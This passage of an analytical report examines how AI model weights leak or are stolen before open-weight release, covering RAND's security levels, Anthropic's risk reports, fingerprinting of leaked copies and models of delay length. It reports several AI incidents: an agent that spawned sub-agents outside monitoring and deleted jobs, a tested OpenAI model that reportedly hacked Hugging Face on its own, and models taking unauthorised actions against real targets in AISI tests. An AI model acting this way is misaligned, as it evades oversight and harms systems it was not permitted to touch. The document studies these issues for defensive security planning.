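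The months from one laboratory are not independent. The same security team guards the model in March and in April, and if its defences are good, both months will be clean. Treating months as independent is a bigger mistake when counting models instead of laboratories. Björkegren also lists 24 closed releases. If their dates were evenly spread, they would have accumulated about 480 clean months by December 2025, and 3/480 gives a much lower limit of 0.6%. But one intruder inside a laboratory's systems might take several models at once, so most of that precision is false. Even the 2.9% limit is an average over a handful of mostly rich companies, and the risk at a smaller developer could be much higher. Among shared copies, one community accounts for several of the leaks, since 4chan users spread both LLaMA and Stable Diffusion. Ranges that treat the leaks as independent events are therefore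 too narrow.

With so few cases, the estimates also depend on how individual leaks are dated and classified. If Mistral sent out miqu in December instead of September, the exposure for shared copies falls by more than two months and the estimated rate rises to over 40%. If the Llama 3.1 files never left Meta's own account, that leak counts under sole custody, and the sole-custody estimate with NovelAI included doubles to about 2% a month.

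The leaks of older models may overstate the risk that an enthusiast will post a very large one. LLaMA and Stable Diffusion excited hobbyists because people could soon run them at home, whereas Kimi K3 needs a rack of data-centre chips. The older cases probably also understate the interest of criminals and intelligence services, who have a much stronger reason to bribe or steal from whoever has a copy if the model can find unknown security flaws.

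## What security assessments say about theft from the developer's own servers

Public leaks reveal little about theft by intelligence services and organised criminals, who have little reason to post a stolen model online. There are also no confirmed thefts to count, so the evidence is mostly expert judgement about what different attackers could steal and developers' statements about whom they can keep out. It suggests that a well-defended laboratory can probably protect its weights from most criminals, but not from a powerful state that makes stealing them a priority.

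### RAND's five security levels

The usual starting point is *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which the American research organisation RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. The report sorts attacks into five classes by the money, skill and infrastructure behind them, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A system at a given level should withstand attacks of the matching class and all weaker ones.

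| Level | Attackers the system should withstand | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | – |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | – |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-backed groups | 4 |
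| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as a top priority | 8 |

SL1 is mostly ordinary security practices, such as strong logins and regular updates. At SL2, the developer applies these practices more thoroughly and keeps the weights only on servers. At SL3, fewer people have access to the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware that limits how fast data can leave. At SL5, the developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving users.

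RAND is more cautious about the top level, SL5, than about the others. It says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while one at SL5 only "could plausibly be claimed" to do so. In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve and thought developers would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) starts to turn SL5 into requirements for data centres.

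Some laboratories may have had trouble meeting much lower security levels. The speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though the speaker expected this to become rarer. A laboratory that allows this practice does not meet RAND's benchmark for SL2.

SL2 also doesn't cover threats from insiders, whom RAND counts among the biggest risks for a system at that level. In the miqu case, a customer's employee posted the files. A developer needs SL3 to protect against a similar person on its own staff. RAND also expects a developer at SL3 to hold its supply chain to the same standard as itself. If that includes hosting partners who receive the weights shortly before launch, few planned releases are likely to meet that standard.

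The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what it would take to stop a state. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. The two highest levels are therefore informed proposals, and no laboratory is known to have tested them against the attackers they are meant to stop.

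### Why RAND's scores are not a theft rate

RAND listed 38 methods of attack, including hacking, bribery and armed break-ins, and scored each from 1 to 5 for how feasible it was for each class of attacker. Eight were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. Protection that works against criminals may therefore not stop some of the methods open to a state.

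We cannot use the scores as probabilities of theft. They apply to an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counts as successful if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker never reaches them. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and RAND combined their views into a rough average rather than a calculated one.

Each score also describes a single operation, and the chance of at least one theft grows with the number of attempts, just as the chance of a leak grows with the number of recipients of a shared model. If one operation has a 2% chance of obtaining a laboratory's weights, the chance that at least one of 50 independent attempts succeeds is about 64%. RAND does not estimate how many attempts a developer should expect.

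To plan with a security level, a developer also needs to know what period of time it covers. If withstanding a top-priority operation means an 80% chance of keeping the attackers out for two years, and the risk is constant, the monthly chance of theft is 1 − 0.8^(1/24), or about 0.9%. Over a two-week closed period, it is about 0.4%. These figures only illustrate what a strong defence might achieve. RAND thought SL5 was out of reach, so the true risk from such an operation was presumably higher, but RAND gave no figure for it.

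A lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. According to RAND, most advanced intruders who are eventually discovered have been inside the system for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

Shortening the closed period reduces the risk of the public leaks described in earlier sections, but it does little to stop an intruder who already has access to the developer's servers when training finishes and can copy the weights on the first day. A developer also cannot improve its security much during a short wait, since some of RAND's stronger measures would take years to put in place.

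### Which attackers Anthropic says it can withstand

Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 describes the limits of ASL-3, the protections the company applies to its more capable models. Under ASL-3, the company aims to keep the weights safe from most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. This aim does not cover state programmes that specifically target the company, about ten non-state groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders". Anthropic wrote that stopping sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers would require more investment in security than it had made so far.

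Anthropic defines "sophisticated" insiders by their access rather than their skill. They include anyone who has lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Claude also runs on the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so ASL-3's exclusion of these insiders could cover many people, depending on whether it includes cloud staff who can reach the machines but have no permission to touch the weights. ASL-3 therefore commits Anthropic to less than RAND's similarly named SL3, which includes protection against insiders.

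The scope of Anthropic's security measures has stayed much the same while its models have become more capable. The ASL-3 measures it introduced in May 2025 were aimed at non-state attackers. The company's second risk report, published in August 2026, still excludes sophisticated insiders and the strongest state attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on the document. Anthropic adds in its report that no leading developer can currently withstand them. Anthropic has an interest in saying that its rivals do no better, but RAND's assessment makes the claim believable.

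Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent because it is adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and because AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defences are maturing. It also argues that stealing the weights becomes more attractive as developers close off other ways of copying a model's abilities.

AI may already be reducing the differences between RAND's classes of attacker. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* covers a separate threat report, in which Anthropic concluded that AI had removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. RAND measures more than skill, since a state can also recruit insiders and pay for years of preparation. But if criminals can now do some of what only states could do in 2024, a defence designed to stop criminals needs to be stronger than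 it was then.

### What outsiders can check

The February report lists ten of Anthropic's security measures. For example, a second employee must approve access to the weights, and only approved company devices can log in to systems that hold them. Anthropic also limits how quickly data can leave sensitive systems, so copying several terabytes takes longer and is easier to notice.

This last measure might suit a short closed period. At a hypothetical limit of one megabyte per second, copying Kimi K3's 1.4 terabytes would take about 16 days, longer than the model's eleven-day closed period. Copying LLaMA's 219 gigabytes would take only about two and a half days. Some of RAND's experts thought such limits were very useful and did little harm to ordinary work, while others thought they were both ineffective and disruptive.

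Outsiders can't easily judge how well Anthropic's measures work, because the August report redacts its caveats to six of the ten and doesn't identify which six. There are good reasons to keep weaknesses from attackers.

A staff member at METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, spent three weeks attacking the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI models' activity, and found several vulnerabilities the company had missed. Anthropic has since fixed only some of them. The exercise did not test whether someone could steal the weights.

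In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had found errors in its processes, including its security processes, while developing the model. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks at the time, but said the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than it claims to have achieved itself. Its scaling policy recommends protection against insiders up to and including the chief executive, and refers to RAND's SL4 (thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The company also plans ambitious research into stopping the world's best-resourced attackers (thezvi, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*), but this plan does not protect its current models.

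A recommendation also does not oblige other developers to do anything. RAND studied how the US government could strengthen the industry's security, looking at sectors such as nuclear power and health care, and concluded that security rules need verification and enforcement. Without these, the public mostly has to take a developer's word that its closed period is secure.

### Failures that went unnoticed

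Two of the incidents in Anthropic's August report show how a control can fail without anyone noticing. In one, an employee gave an AI agent a task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Staff found out because the jobs had disappeared, but copying a file would leave no such obvious damage.

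In the other incident, a safeguard against biological misuse was switched off for nearly a year for about 50,000 people giving feedback on the company's models. The same setting stopped the system from recording what the safeguard would have flagged. Anthropic later searched the conversations it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. As far as anyone knows, neither incident exposed any weights, but both are reasons to be cautious about treating a list of security measures as proof that they all work.

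The intrusion at Fireworks AI was a reminder that developers can also lose control of weights through another company's systems. Hugging Face had suffered an intrusion in July 2026. CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026) reported that the attacker was an AI model OpenAI was testing, and that it had acted on its own.

It is unclear whether that intrusion exposed any weights that developers had uploaded privately before a release. A developer that uploads early relies on the platform's security as well as its own. Anthropic blocks its staff from storing weights outside its own secure systems, but a developer preparing an open-weight release has to lift any such rule at some point.

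The developer can at least wait until shortly before release to upload the weights to the public platform. At 220 megabytes per second, the speed at which Shawn Presser downloaded LLaMA from Meta, uploading all of Kimi K3 would take less than two hours. Hosting companies may need their copies earlier for testing, but the public platform usually does not.

The Hugging Face attack also involved an attacker outside RAND's classes, which describe only people and organisations. Soon afterwards, the UK's AI Security Institute ran a hacking challenge 122 times on several models with internet access. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real targets. Claude Mythos 5, which the institute tested without its normal safeguards, took 17 of them. Developers often use a closed period for this kind of testing, so they need to contain the model as well as protect its files.

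### The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview

The breach of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much more a developer can do when outsiders have only used a model than when they have its weights. A private online group gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Bloomberg's source supported the account with screenshots and a live demonstration, and that the source said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity.

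Anthropic's August report confirms that contractors at outside companies gained unauthorised access to the model in April and could use it for about two weeks. This was probably the breach Bloomberg had reported, given the timing and the route through a contractor, although the blogger's summary doesn't connect the two. Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not reach the weights or any customer data.

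Anthropic was able to end all use through the stolen access within 90 minutes because the model had stayed on servers it controlled. Meta had reacted almost as quickly to the LLaMA leak, but too late to stop people from using and sharing the files.

Anthropic could also check what the intruders had done. The contractors had been able to use Mythos without its usual restrictions, but thezvi notes that Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk to be low. If Anthropic had found someone using Mythos to look for flaws in a program, it could have warned the program's developer. Meta had no way to check what people did with LLaMA after they downloaded it.

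Anthropic still could not take back the model's answers, which the users could have saved or used to train another model, or undo the two weeks of access before it learned of the problem. If a closed period lasts only two weeks, an access breach of that length could use up the defenders' entire head start, even though nobody stole the weights.

### Security in frameworks for open-weight release

A model awaiting an open-weight release needs the same protection as a permanently closed model, even if only for a few weeks. Published guidance tends to cover either closed models or open ones. RAND addresses weights that a developer needs to keep secret, and notes that guarding copies of a model has no value once the model is public. The speaker in the FAR.AI talk likewise set open-weight models aside as "a whole other situation".

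Tse and colleagues recommend a staged release for models with tolerable but significant risks, and give GLM-5.3 as an example. But their framework does not require any particular level of security while the weights remain closed, or a plan for responding to a leak. They do mention that the EU's Code of Practice requires cybersecurity protections for the riskiest open models, and that others have proposed emergency plans for developers.

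If a model proves too dangerous after its release, Tse and colleagues advise developers to rely on the wider ecosystem, such as hosting platforms, to respond. The same would apply after a leak, but the developer would have had less time to prepare those responses. RAND also considers it important to plan for a stolen model, but its report does not cover such planning.

Developers might forgo the higher security levels because SL4 requires significant sacrifices in productivity and convenience, which are hard to justify for a model they will give away in two weeks. That choice may be reasonable, but a developer who makes it should plan as if a capable state could have the model from the first day, and not count the whole closed period as a head start over every attacker.

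### How much a theft by a state would matter

One reply is that theft by a state makes little difference, because the state could get a comparable model anyway. Commey, for example, lists models released abroad among the other routes open to sophisticated attackers. Anthropic has made a related point, that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for China's military and security services. The blogger who reviewed the August report thinks GLM-5.3, whose weights are public, is as capable as the restricted Mythos 5.

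This reply is convincing when the closed model is only about as good as others the state can already use, but weaker when it is well ahead of them. A stolen copy would then save the state months of work, and if the model finds security flaws, defenders might be fixing those flaws during the same months. But RAND expects the most capable states to know of several unreported flaws already, so the model might add less to their abilities than to an ordinary criminal's.

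Even if the state gains a lot from a stolen model, the closed period can still protect people from other attackers, because a foreign intelligence service that keeps the model to itself does not help them. In Commey's model, opportunistic attackers are unlikely to find a substitute on their own, so a public release gives them almost the full benefit of the model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, similarly want developers to secure their weights chiefly to keep them from terrorists and other rogue actors.

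A developer that discovers such a theft may therefore still have good reason to keep the weights closed. Publishing them early would help defenders catch up with the state, but it would also give the model to every criminal who still lacked it. Giving more defenders access to the hosted version would usually be a better first step.

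## Experiments on tracing a leaked copy to its source

A developer that shares copies of a model can hide a different fingerprint in each one. If a copy leaks, the developer can use its fingerprint to identify who received it. This worked well in recent experiments, at least when nobody had tried very hard to remove the fingerprint. The experiments did not test whether the threat of exposure would deter leaks.

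### How a fingerprint identifies a recipient

The developer gives each recipient a code, such as a string of 16 digits, and keeps a private list of the codes. It encodes each recipient's digits as small changes to the weights in the copy it sends them. If a copy leaks, the developer extracts the code and compares it with every code on the list. Later changes to the model may garble some of the digits, so the developer has to decide how close a match must be to count.

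Some marks are in the weights, so the developer needs the file to read them. Others are in the model's behaviour, and the developer checks for them by entering a secret prompt and looking for an unusual answer, which also works on a copy running behind a website. *EmbTracker* (2026) argues that weight marks are of limited use because owners often cannot get the file of a suspect model. This is less of a problem after a weight leak, since the developer can download the file like anyone else. Behaviour marks are more useful against a thief who sells access to a stolen model, but neither kind helps if the thief keeps the model private.

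A fingerprint is harder to lose than the download link found in the LLaMA torrent. It also gives more information than a watermark that is the same in every copy, as miqu's may have been. According to *EmbTracker*, most watermarks based on a model's behaviour also show only whether the watermark is present.

### Three experiments

Liu, Shin and Wang (2026), in *Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, marked copies of five open-weight language models. Each model contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them to process each piece of text. The researchers changed the weights so that a secret phrase makes the router pick a particular expert. Using 16 secret phrases, with four possible experts for each, gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion, possible codes. The developer can read a code from the router's choices, from the weights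 or, less reliably, from the model's answers.

The method takes little computing because the developer does not train each copy separately. It prepares 64 small sets of weight changes, one for each expert that each phrase could select, and adds the 16 that make up a recipient's code. For the smallest model, preparation took 1.3 hours on one data-centre chip, and each new copy then took 0.6 seconds. *Prompt2Fingerprint* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also avoids retraining, by using a second network to generate the weight changes from a written description of the mark.

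In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models*, Nasery, Hayase and colleagues (2025) marked Llama 3.1 8B by making it give sensible but unlikely answers to particular prompts, such as "Deutsch" when asked for the official language of Germany. They fitted 24,576 of these prompt-answer pairs into a single copy of the model with little loss of quality, but that is not the number of copies they could tell apart.

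One proposed method distinguishes copies by giving each one a random selection of pairs, each made up of a prompt and a special answer. It was tested for 2,048 copies. If there are 2,048 pairs and each copy has a 24.3% chance of receiving any given pair, a copy receives about 498 of them. When the developer tries every prompt on a leaked copy, it gets about 498 special answers. The true recipient's list contains all of those pairs, while an innocent recipient's list contains about 121 of them.

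In *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026) altered the part of Stable Diffusion 2 that produces the final picture, so that every image contains a hidden 48-bit code. A separate network reads the code, so the developer needs only an image made with the leaked copy to trace that copy to its source.

| | Liu and colleagues | Nasery and colleagues | Fei and colleagues |
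|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Five language models, 7 to 31 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
| Copies told apart | 10,000 | 2,048 | 10,000 |
| Correct identification | 100% from the file; full code recovered in 97.5% of tests using text alone | Nearly 100%, even with three recipients colluding | Nearly 100% |
| False matches | None on the five unmarked originals | Few on 14 unmarked models | None in about a million comparisons at a strict setting |
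| Survival after fine-tuning | At least 98% of the code | 77% of 1,024 pairs | Over 90% of the code |
| Survival after quantisation | Whole code at 4 bits with two advanced methods | Not tested | Better than earlier methods |
| Merging | Not tested with unrelated models | 61% of pairs survive an equal merge | Merging two marked copies ruins the images |

The marks slightly reduce a model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues found that marked copies kept 96.9% of the original models' accuracy on four sets of tasks, but one model's score on school mathematics fell from 67.4% to 62.7%. Outside testers with marked copies would therefore test a slightly different model from the one the developer plans to release. The difference is probably too small to matter for most safety tests, but the developer should check.

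### Fine-tuning, quantisation and merging

People start altering a leaked model almost at once, as they did with LLaMA and miqu, so a useful mark has to survive ordinary changes. The fine-tuning tests were encouraging but fairly light. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned their marked models on only 600 examples, in 300 steps of two examples each. Nasery and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on a standard set of instructions and answers, and found that the survival rate fell as they inserted more marks, from 77% with 1,024 marks to just over 60% with 8,192.

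A developer can afford to lose some of the marks. Nasery and colleagues chose each special answer at random from three candidates, so an unrelated model should give the right one at most a third of the time. If the developer tries *M* prompts and requires *m* matches, the chance that an unrelated model passes is at most

exp(−(2/*M*)(*m* − *M*/3)²).

If the test uses 100 prompts and requires 60 matches, the chance that an unrelated model passes is less than one in a million. A fine-tuned copy that still gave 77 of the 100 expected answers would pass.

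Fingerprints can also survive quantisation, which matters because the leaked miqu files were quantised. In Liu and colleagues' tests, marks remained readable at 4 bits per weight. With two of the three quantisation methods, the code in the router became unreadable only at 2 bits, when the models were nearly useless. *LineageMark* (2026) reports slightly weaker results for a different weight mark in a much smaller model. The researchers recovered all four users' marks completely at 8 bits, and more than 90% of each at 4 bits.

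Merging destroys more of the marks. When Nasery and colleagues averaged a marked model equally with a related unmarked model, 61% of the pairs survived, but only about 10% survived when the marked model made up a fifth of the mixture. Still, a developer tracing a leak will usually want the first upload, which is likely to be less altered than later merges made from it.

Researchers who design a mark also tend to choose the tests. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compared a new method with two older ones, including Nasery and colleagues', and concluded that only the new one was both robust and hard to notice. The new method's designers also had an interest in that result. When a mark survives attacks chosen by its designers, that is only moderate evidence that it would survive someone else's attempts to remove it.

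### When a match is enough to accuse someone

Suppose a developer has given copies to 500 recipients, and each comparison has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false match. The chance of at least one false match in 500 comparisons is 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰, or about 5%.

A recipient whose code matches is not necessarily 95% likely to be the source, because the leak may not have come from a recipient. For example, an employee of the developer could have leaked an unmarked copy, or an intruder could have stolen one.

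Suppose that only 100 of 1,000 leaks came from recipients, and that the true source's code always matches. The true source would be the only match in about 95 of those 100 cases. In about 43 of the other 900, exactly one innocent recipient would match by chance. If the developer finds a single match, the chance that the matching recipient is innocent is therefore 43 in 138, or about 31%. If half of all leaks came from recipients, that chance would be about 5%.

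The chance of a false match drops to 1 in 10,000 if the developer already has reason to suspect one recipient and tests only that recipient's code. Searching the whole list is a good way to find a suspect, but the developer should look for separate evidence, such as access logs, before making an accusation.

Requiring a closer match also makes false matches rarer. Fei and colleagues found a false match rate of about 1 in 10,000 with a threshold of 35 matching digits out of 48. With a threshold of 41, they had no false matches in 1,024,000 comparisons and still recognised every genuine match. By the rule used earlier for leak rates, the 95% upper limit on the false match rate is 3 divided by 1,024,000, or about 3 in a million. With 500 recipients, the chance of any false match would then be at most about 0.15%. The true limit is probably somewhat higher, because the comparisons appear to have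 reused the same images and so were not fully independent.

There is less evidence on false accusations for language models. Liu and colleagues found no false matches on unmarked models, but they tested only the five originals. *BlackCATT* (2026) distinguishes blaming the wrong recipient for a real leak from matching a model that was never stolen. It tested for the second error by checking 250 unrelated image classifiers against the marks of 60 participants, and the false accusation rate was close to what its theory predicted. A developer of language models would need a similarly large test before relying on a very low false match rate.

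Even a correct match identifies only which copy leaked, not who leaked it, as with the LLaMA download link. The match may be reason enough for the developer to stop sharing models with that copy's recipient, but it does not show that the recipient meant to leak anything.

### Collusion and deliberate removal

Several recipients may combine their copies to blur the marks that distinguish them. Liu and colleagues chose codes that leave traces of each contributor in the combined model. With their default code, they could identify every member of a group of up to five among 10,000 recipients, or up to eight among 1,000. Switching from 16 digits with four possible values each to 12 digits with 16 possible values each raised the limit for 10,000 recipients to 20. When the evidence fits more than one group, the method identifies no one.

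Nasery and colleagues rely on the prompt-answer pairs that colluders happen to share. Three colluders, each with 24.3% of 2,048 pairs, would have about 29 in common. Their copies give the same answers to those prompts, so the colluders cannot find the shared pairs by looking for disagreements. But the number of pairs needed to guarantee identification rises very steeply with the size of the group.

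Fei and colleagues instead try to make collusion pointless. They rearrange part of each copy so that it still produces the same images but is incompatible with the other copies. When two recipients average their copies, the combined model produces much worse images. This is more useful than tracing during a closed period, because it can prevent a usable leak rather than identify the source afterwards. But it doesn't stop a single recipient from posting an unaltered copy.

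Deliberate removal of the marks is a bigger worry when the leaker is skilled and well funded. Liu and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot afford to train an equivalent model or distil the leaked one at scale, which may not be true of a state. They also assume that the unmarked original stays secret. A developer planning an open-weight release will eventually publish that original, and comparing it with the leaked copy could then expose the marks. The developer should therefore examine any leaked copy promptly and record what it finds.

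Tse and colleagues warn that watermarks and fingerprints are harder to sustain in open-weight models than in hosted ones. A recipient can alter a copy as often as they like, and the developer cannot strengthen the mark once the copy is out.

### Would marked copies deter leakers?

By the time a developer can read a fingerprint in a leaked file, the weights are already public. Identifying the source may help the developer decide whom to trust next time, but it does not restore the closed period. A fingerprint protects the current model only if it makes recipients less willing to leak or more careful with their copies.

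Researchers often hope that marking copies will deter leaks. *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes* (2023) lists deterring unlawful sharing as one of its aims, alongside finding the source of a leak. But the experiments measure how accurately a mark identifies a copy. Testing deterrence would mean comparing the behaviour of recipients who know their copies are marked with that of similar recipients whose copies are unmarked. Because leaks are rare, such a trial would need a great many recipients.

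LLaMA and miqu both leaked despite some form of identifying mark, which is evidence that such marks do not strongly deter leaks. The evidence is weak because neither leaker is known to have been aware of the mark.

Hollywood offers a rough comparison, since studios have long put individual marks in the preview copies they send to awards voters. In 2004 they traced leaked copies to an actor who voted for the Academy Awards, and the Academy expelled him. Preview copies still leaked in later years, including one of *The Hateful Eight* in December 2015, though the threat of exposure may have prevented other leaks. An awards voter has a career in the industry to lose, unlike some of the people who might apply for a research copy of a model.

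Even a strong deterrent would leave a considerable risk with many recipients. In the earlier example, a thousand recipients who each had a one in a thousand chance of leaking gave a 63% chance of at least one leak. If marking the copies halved each recipient's chance, the total would fall to 39%. To bring the total below 10%, marking would have to cut each recipient's chance by about nine-tenths, and there is no evidence that fingerprints have so large an effect.

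A developer could make marks more of a deterrent by telling recipients about them in advance and giving each person a separately marked copy, which can take less than a second to make. Individual copies would be practical for a small model, but few organisations would want to store 1.4 terabytes per employee for a model the size of Kimi K3, so the mark would probably identify only the organisation.

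## How leak risk limits the useful length of a delay

A developer that plans a twelve-month closed period may get less time if the weights leak. Given a leak rate, we can calculate how much of the planned time to expect and when a longer plan does more harm than good. We derived the formulas and numbers below ourselves, except for the head-start formula and the results credited to named papers.

### How long a planned closed period lasts

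Suppose the leak rate is a constant *L* per month, meaning a leak is equally likely at any moment while the weights are still private. The chance that a closed period planned for *T* months ends without a leak is then e^(−*LT*). When *L* is small, *L* is almost equal to the chance of a leak in any one month, but at *L* = 0.5 the monthly chance is only 39%.

To find the average length, consider a single day of the plan, *t* months in. That day counts only if nobody has leaked the weights by then, which has a chance of e^(−*Lt*). Adding up these chances over the whole plan gives an average length of

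(1 − e^(−*LT*))/*L* months.

The average can never exceed 1/*L*, however long the plan. At a leak rate of 5% a month, the ceiling is 20 months.

| Planned length | Chance of reaching the end | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 74% | 5.2 months |
| 12 months | 55% | 9.0 months |
| 24 months | 30% | 14.0 months |

Doubling the planned closed period from 12 months to 24 adds only five months on average, and the actual length varies a lot. When a leak cuts short a 12-month plan, the closed period lasts about 5.4 months on average, so defenders who leave their most important fixes until late in the plan take a considerable risk.

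If recipients leak independently, their leak rates add up. Fifty recipients at 1% a month each give *L* = 0.5. A closed period planned for three months then has a 22% chance of reaching its end and lasts 1.6 months on average. Planning a longer period can't raise that average above two months.

### When a shorter plan is better

A high leak rate makes a closed period less valuable. Whether the developer should therefore plan a shorter one depends on what it does after a leak.

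Suppose the closed period is worth *b* a month for as long as it holds, because defenders can prepare and attackers have to wait. It also costs law-abiding users *c* a month, since they cannot use the weights. If the developer sticks to its original date after a leak, these users go on losing *c* a month while everyone else uses the leaked copy. Stanford's Alpaca researchers were in this position in March 2023, when they held back their weights although LLaMA was already on a torrent. The plan's total value is

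*b*(1 − e^(−*LT*))/*L* − *cT*.

Adding another day to the plan costs *c* for certain but brings in *b* only if the weights are still private on that day. The extra day is worth having as long as *b*e^(−*LT*) is greater than *c*, so the best length is

*T* = ln(*b*/*c*)/*L*.

If a month of closure brings three times as much benefit as harm, the best planned length is about 22 months at *L* = 0.05 and 2.2 months at *L* = 0.5. In both cases, the planned closure ends when the chance that the weights have not leaked falls to *c*/*b*, here one in three.

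A small mistake about the length of the delay does little harm. At *L* = 0.5, the best plan is worth 1.8 times the monthly cost *c*, and a three-month plan is worth 1.7 times *c*. But a six-month plan has a slightly negative value, so the developer would do better to publish on the first day.

All this changes if the developer publishes the weights as soon as they leak. A leak then ends both the daily benefit *b* of the closed period and the daily loss *c* to law-abiding users. An extra day of delay is worth *b* − *c* if the weights haven't leaked by then, and nothing if they have. The leak rate affects how likely the developer is to get that day, but whether the day is worth adding depends only on whether *b* exceeds *c*.

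In practice *b* falls as defenders finish their work. Suppose it starts at three times *c* and declines steadily to zero over a year, so that it equals *c* after eight months. A developer that would publish after a leak should then plan an eight-month delay, whatever the leak rate. Leaks reduce the value of that plan from 8.0 times *c* to 7.0 at *L* = 0.05 and 3.0 at *L* = 0.5. A developer that would keep to its planned date even after a leak should plan a delay of about 6.5 months at *L* = 0.05 and 1.9 months at *L* = 0.5.

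Publishing after a leak looks clearly better under this formula, but the formula leaves out two drawbacks. An official release is easier to find and install than a torrent, so it helps opportunists who would not have looked for the leaked copy. And if a developer promises to publish after any leak, a recipient who wants the weights public has a good reason to leak them. The developer can avoid the second problem by keeping its policy private.

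### The race between defenders and attackers

A closed period protects people only if defenders finish something during it. Commey models this as a race. Defenders with early access deploy their protection at a rate of *m* a year, and attackers obtain a substitute at a rate of *s* a year. The developer publishes after *T* years. The chance that the defenders finish before the attackers get a substitute and before the release is

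*m*/(*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*T*)).

The first part is the chance that the defenders would win a race with no deadline. The second is the chance that either side finishes before the deadline.

In Commey's baseline, *m* is 2.5 and *s* is 0.95, so defenders take almost five months on average and attackers take just over a year. With a one-year window, the defenders win 70% of the time. A long window cannot make up for slow defenders. With *m* = 0.5 and *s* = 4, they win 11% of the time in a one-year window, and would win at most one time in nine however long the window lasted.

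The paper's fuller model, which also counts the benefits of open access and the harm from misuse, gives a best window of 1.72 years with baseline inputs. Commey warns against reading this as a recommendation because it is close to the calculation's two-year maximum. The best policy also changes with the inputs.

Commey counts leakage in general among the routes to a substitute, but acknowledges that the model omits leaks by the selected recipients. We extend the model to include them. Because the rates of independent routes add up, we can add the recipients' combined leak rate to *s*. If each of fifty recipients leaks at a rate of 1% a month, their combined rate is 6 a year, which raises *s* from 0.95 to 6.95. The defenders' chance of winning then falls from 70% to 26%.

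This estimate is somewhat pessimistic for a very large model, because attackers may need time to get a leaked copy running. It is also an average over defenders who all depend on the same weights staying private, so one early leak would cut short the time they all have to prepare.

Leaks matter much less in a short window. With the same baseline rates and a two-week window, the defenders have about a 9% chance of finishing in time without leaks from recipients and an 8% chance with them. Almost all failures happen because two weeks is too short for defenders who need five months on average. If they needed only two weeks, their chances would be 62% without those leaks and 57% with them. A developer planning a short hold should therefore probably focus more on helping defenders work quickly than on small reductions in the leak rate.

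A published fix can show an attacker where the flaw is, so *m* has to include the time it takes users to receive and install the update. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per release.

Landolt and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion about early access using a different model, in which a laboratory chooses how to release an AI system and defenders and attackers then respond. Giving defenders the system first was the laboratory's best choice in 80–95% of simulated cases. These percentages depend on inputs estimated with a procedure they call LLM-Delphi, named after a method of polling experts in rounds, and are not a success rate for real releases. They also favour staged release over permanent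 closure for dangerous systems that are safe enough to deploy at all.

### Substitutes set a second limit

The gap between closed models and open-weight ones gives a rough idea of how soon attackers can get a substitute.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), gives the best-documented estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones at hacking. In July 2026 AISI compared GLM-5.2, released in June, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier. On simulated attacks against whole networks, it matched a model released nearly seven months earlier, though AISI regards this result as weaker evidence because it had fewer such tests. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

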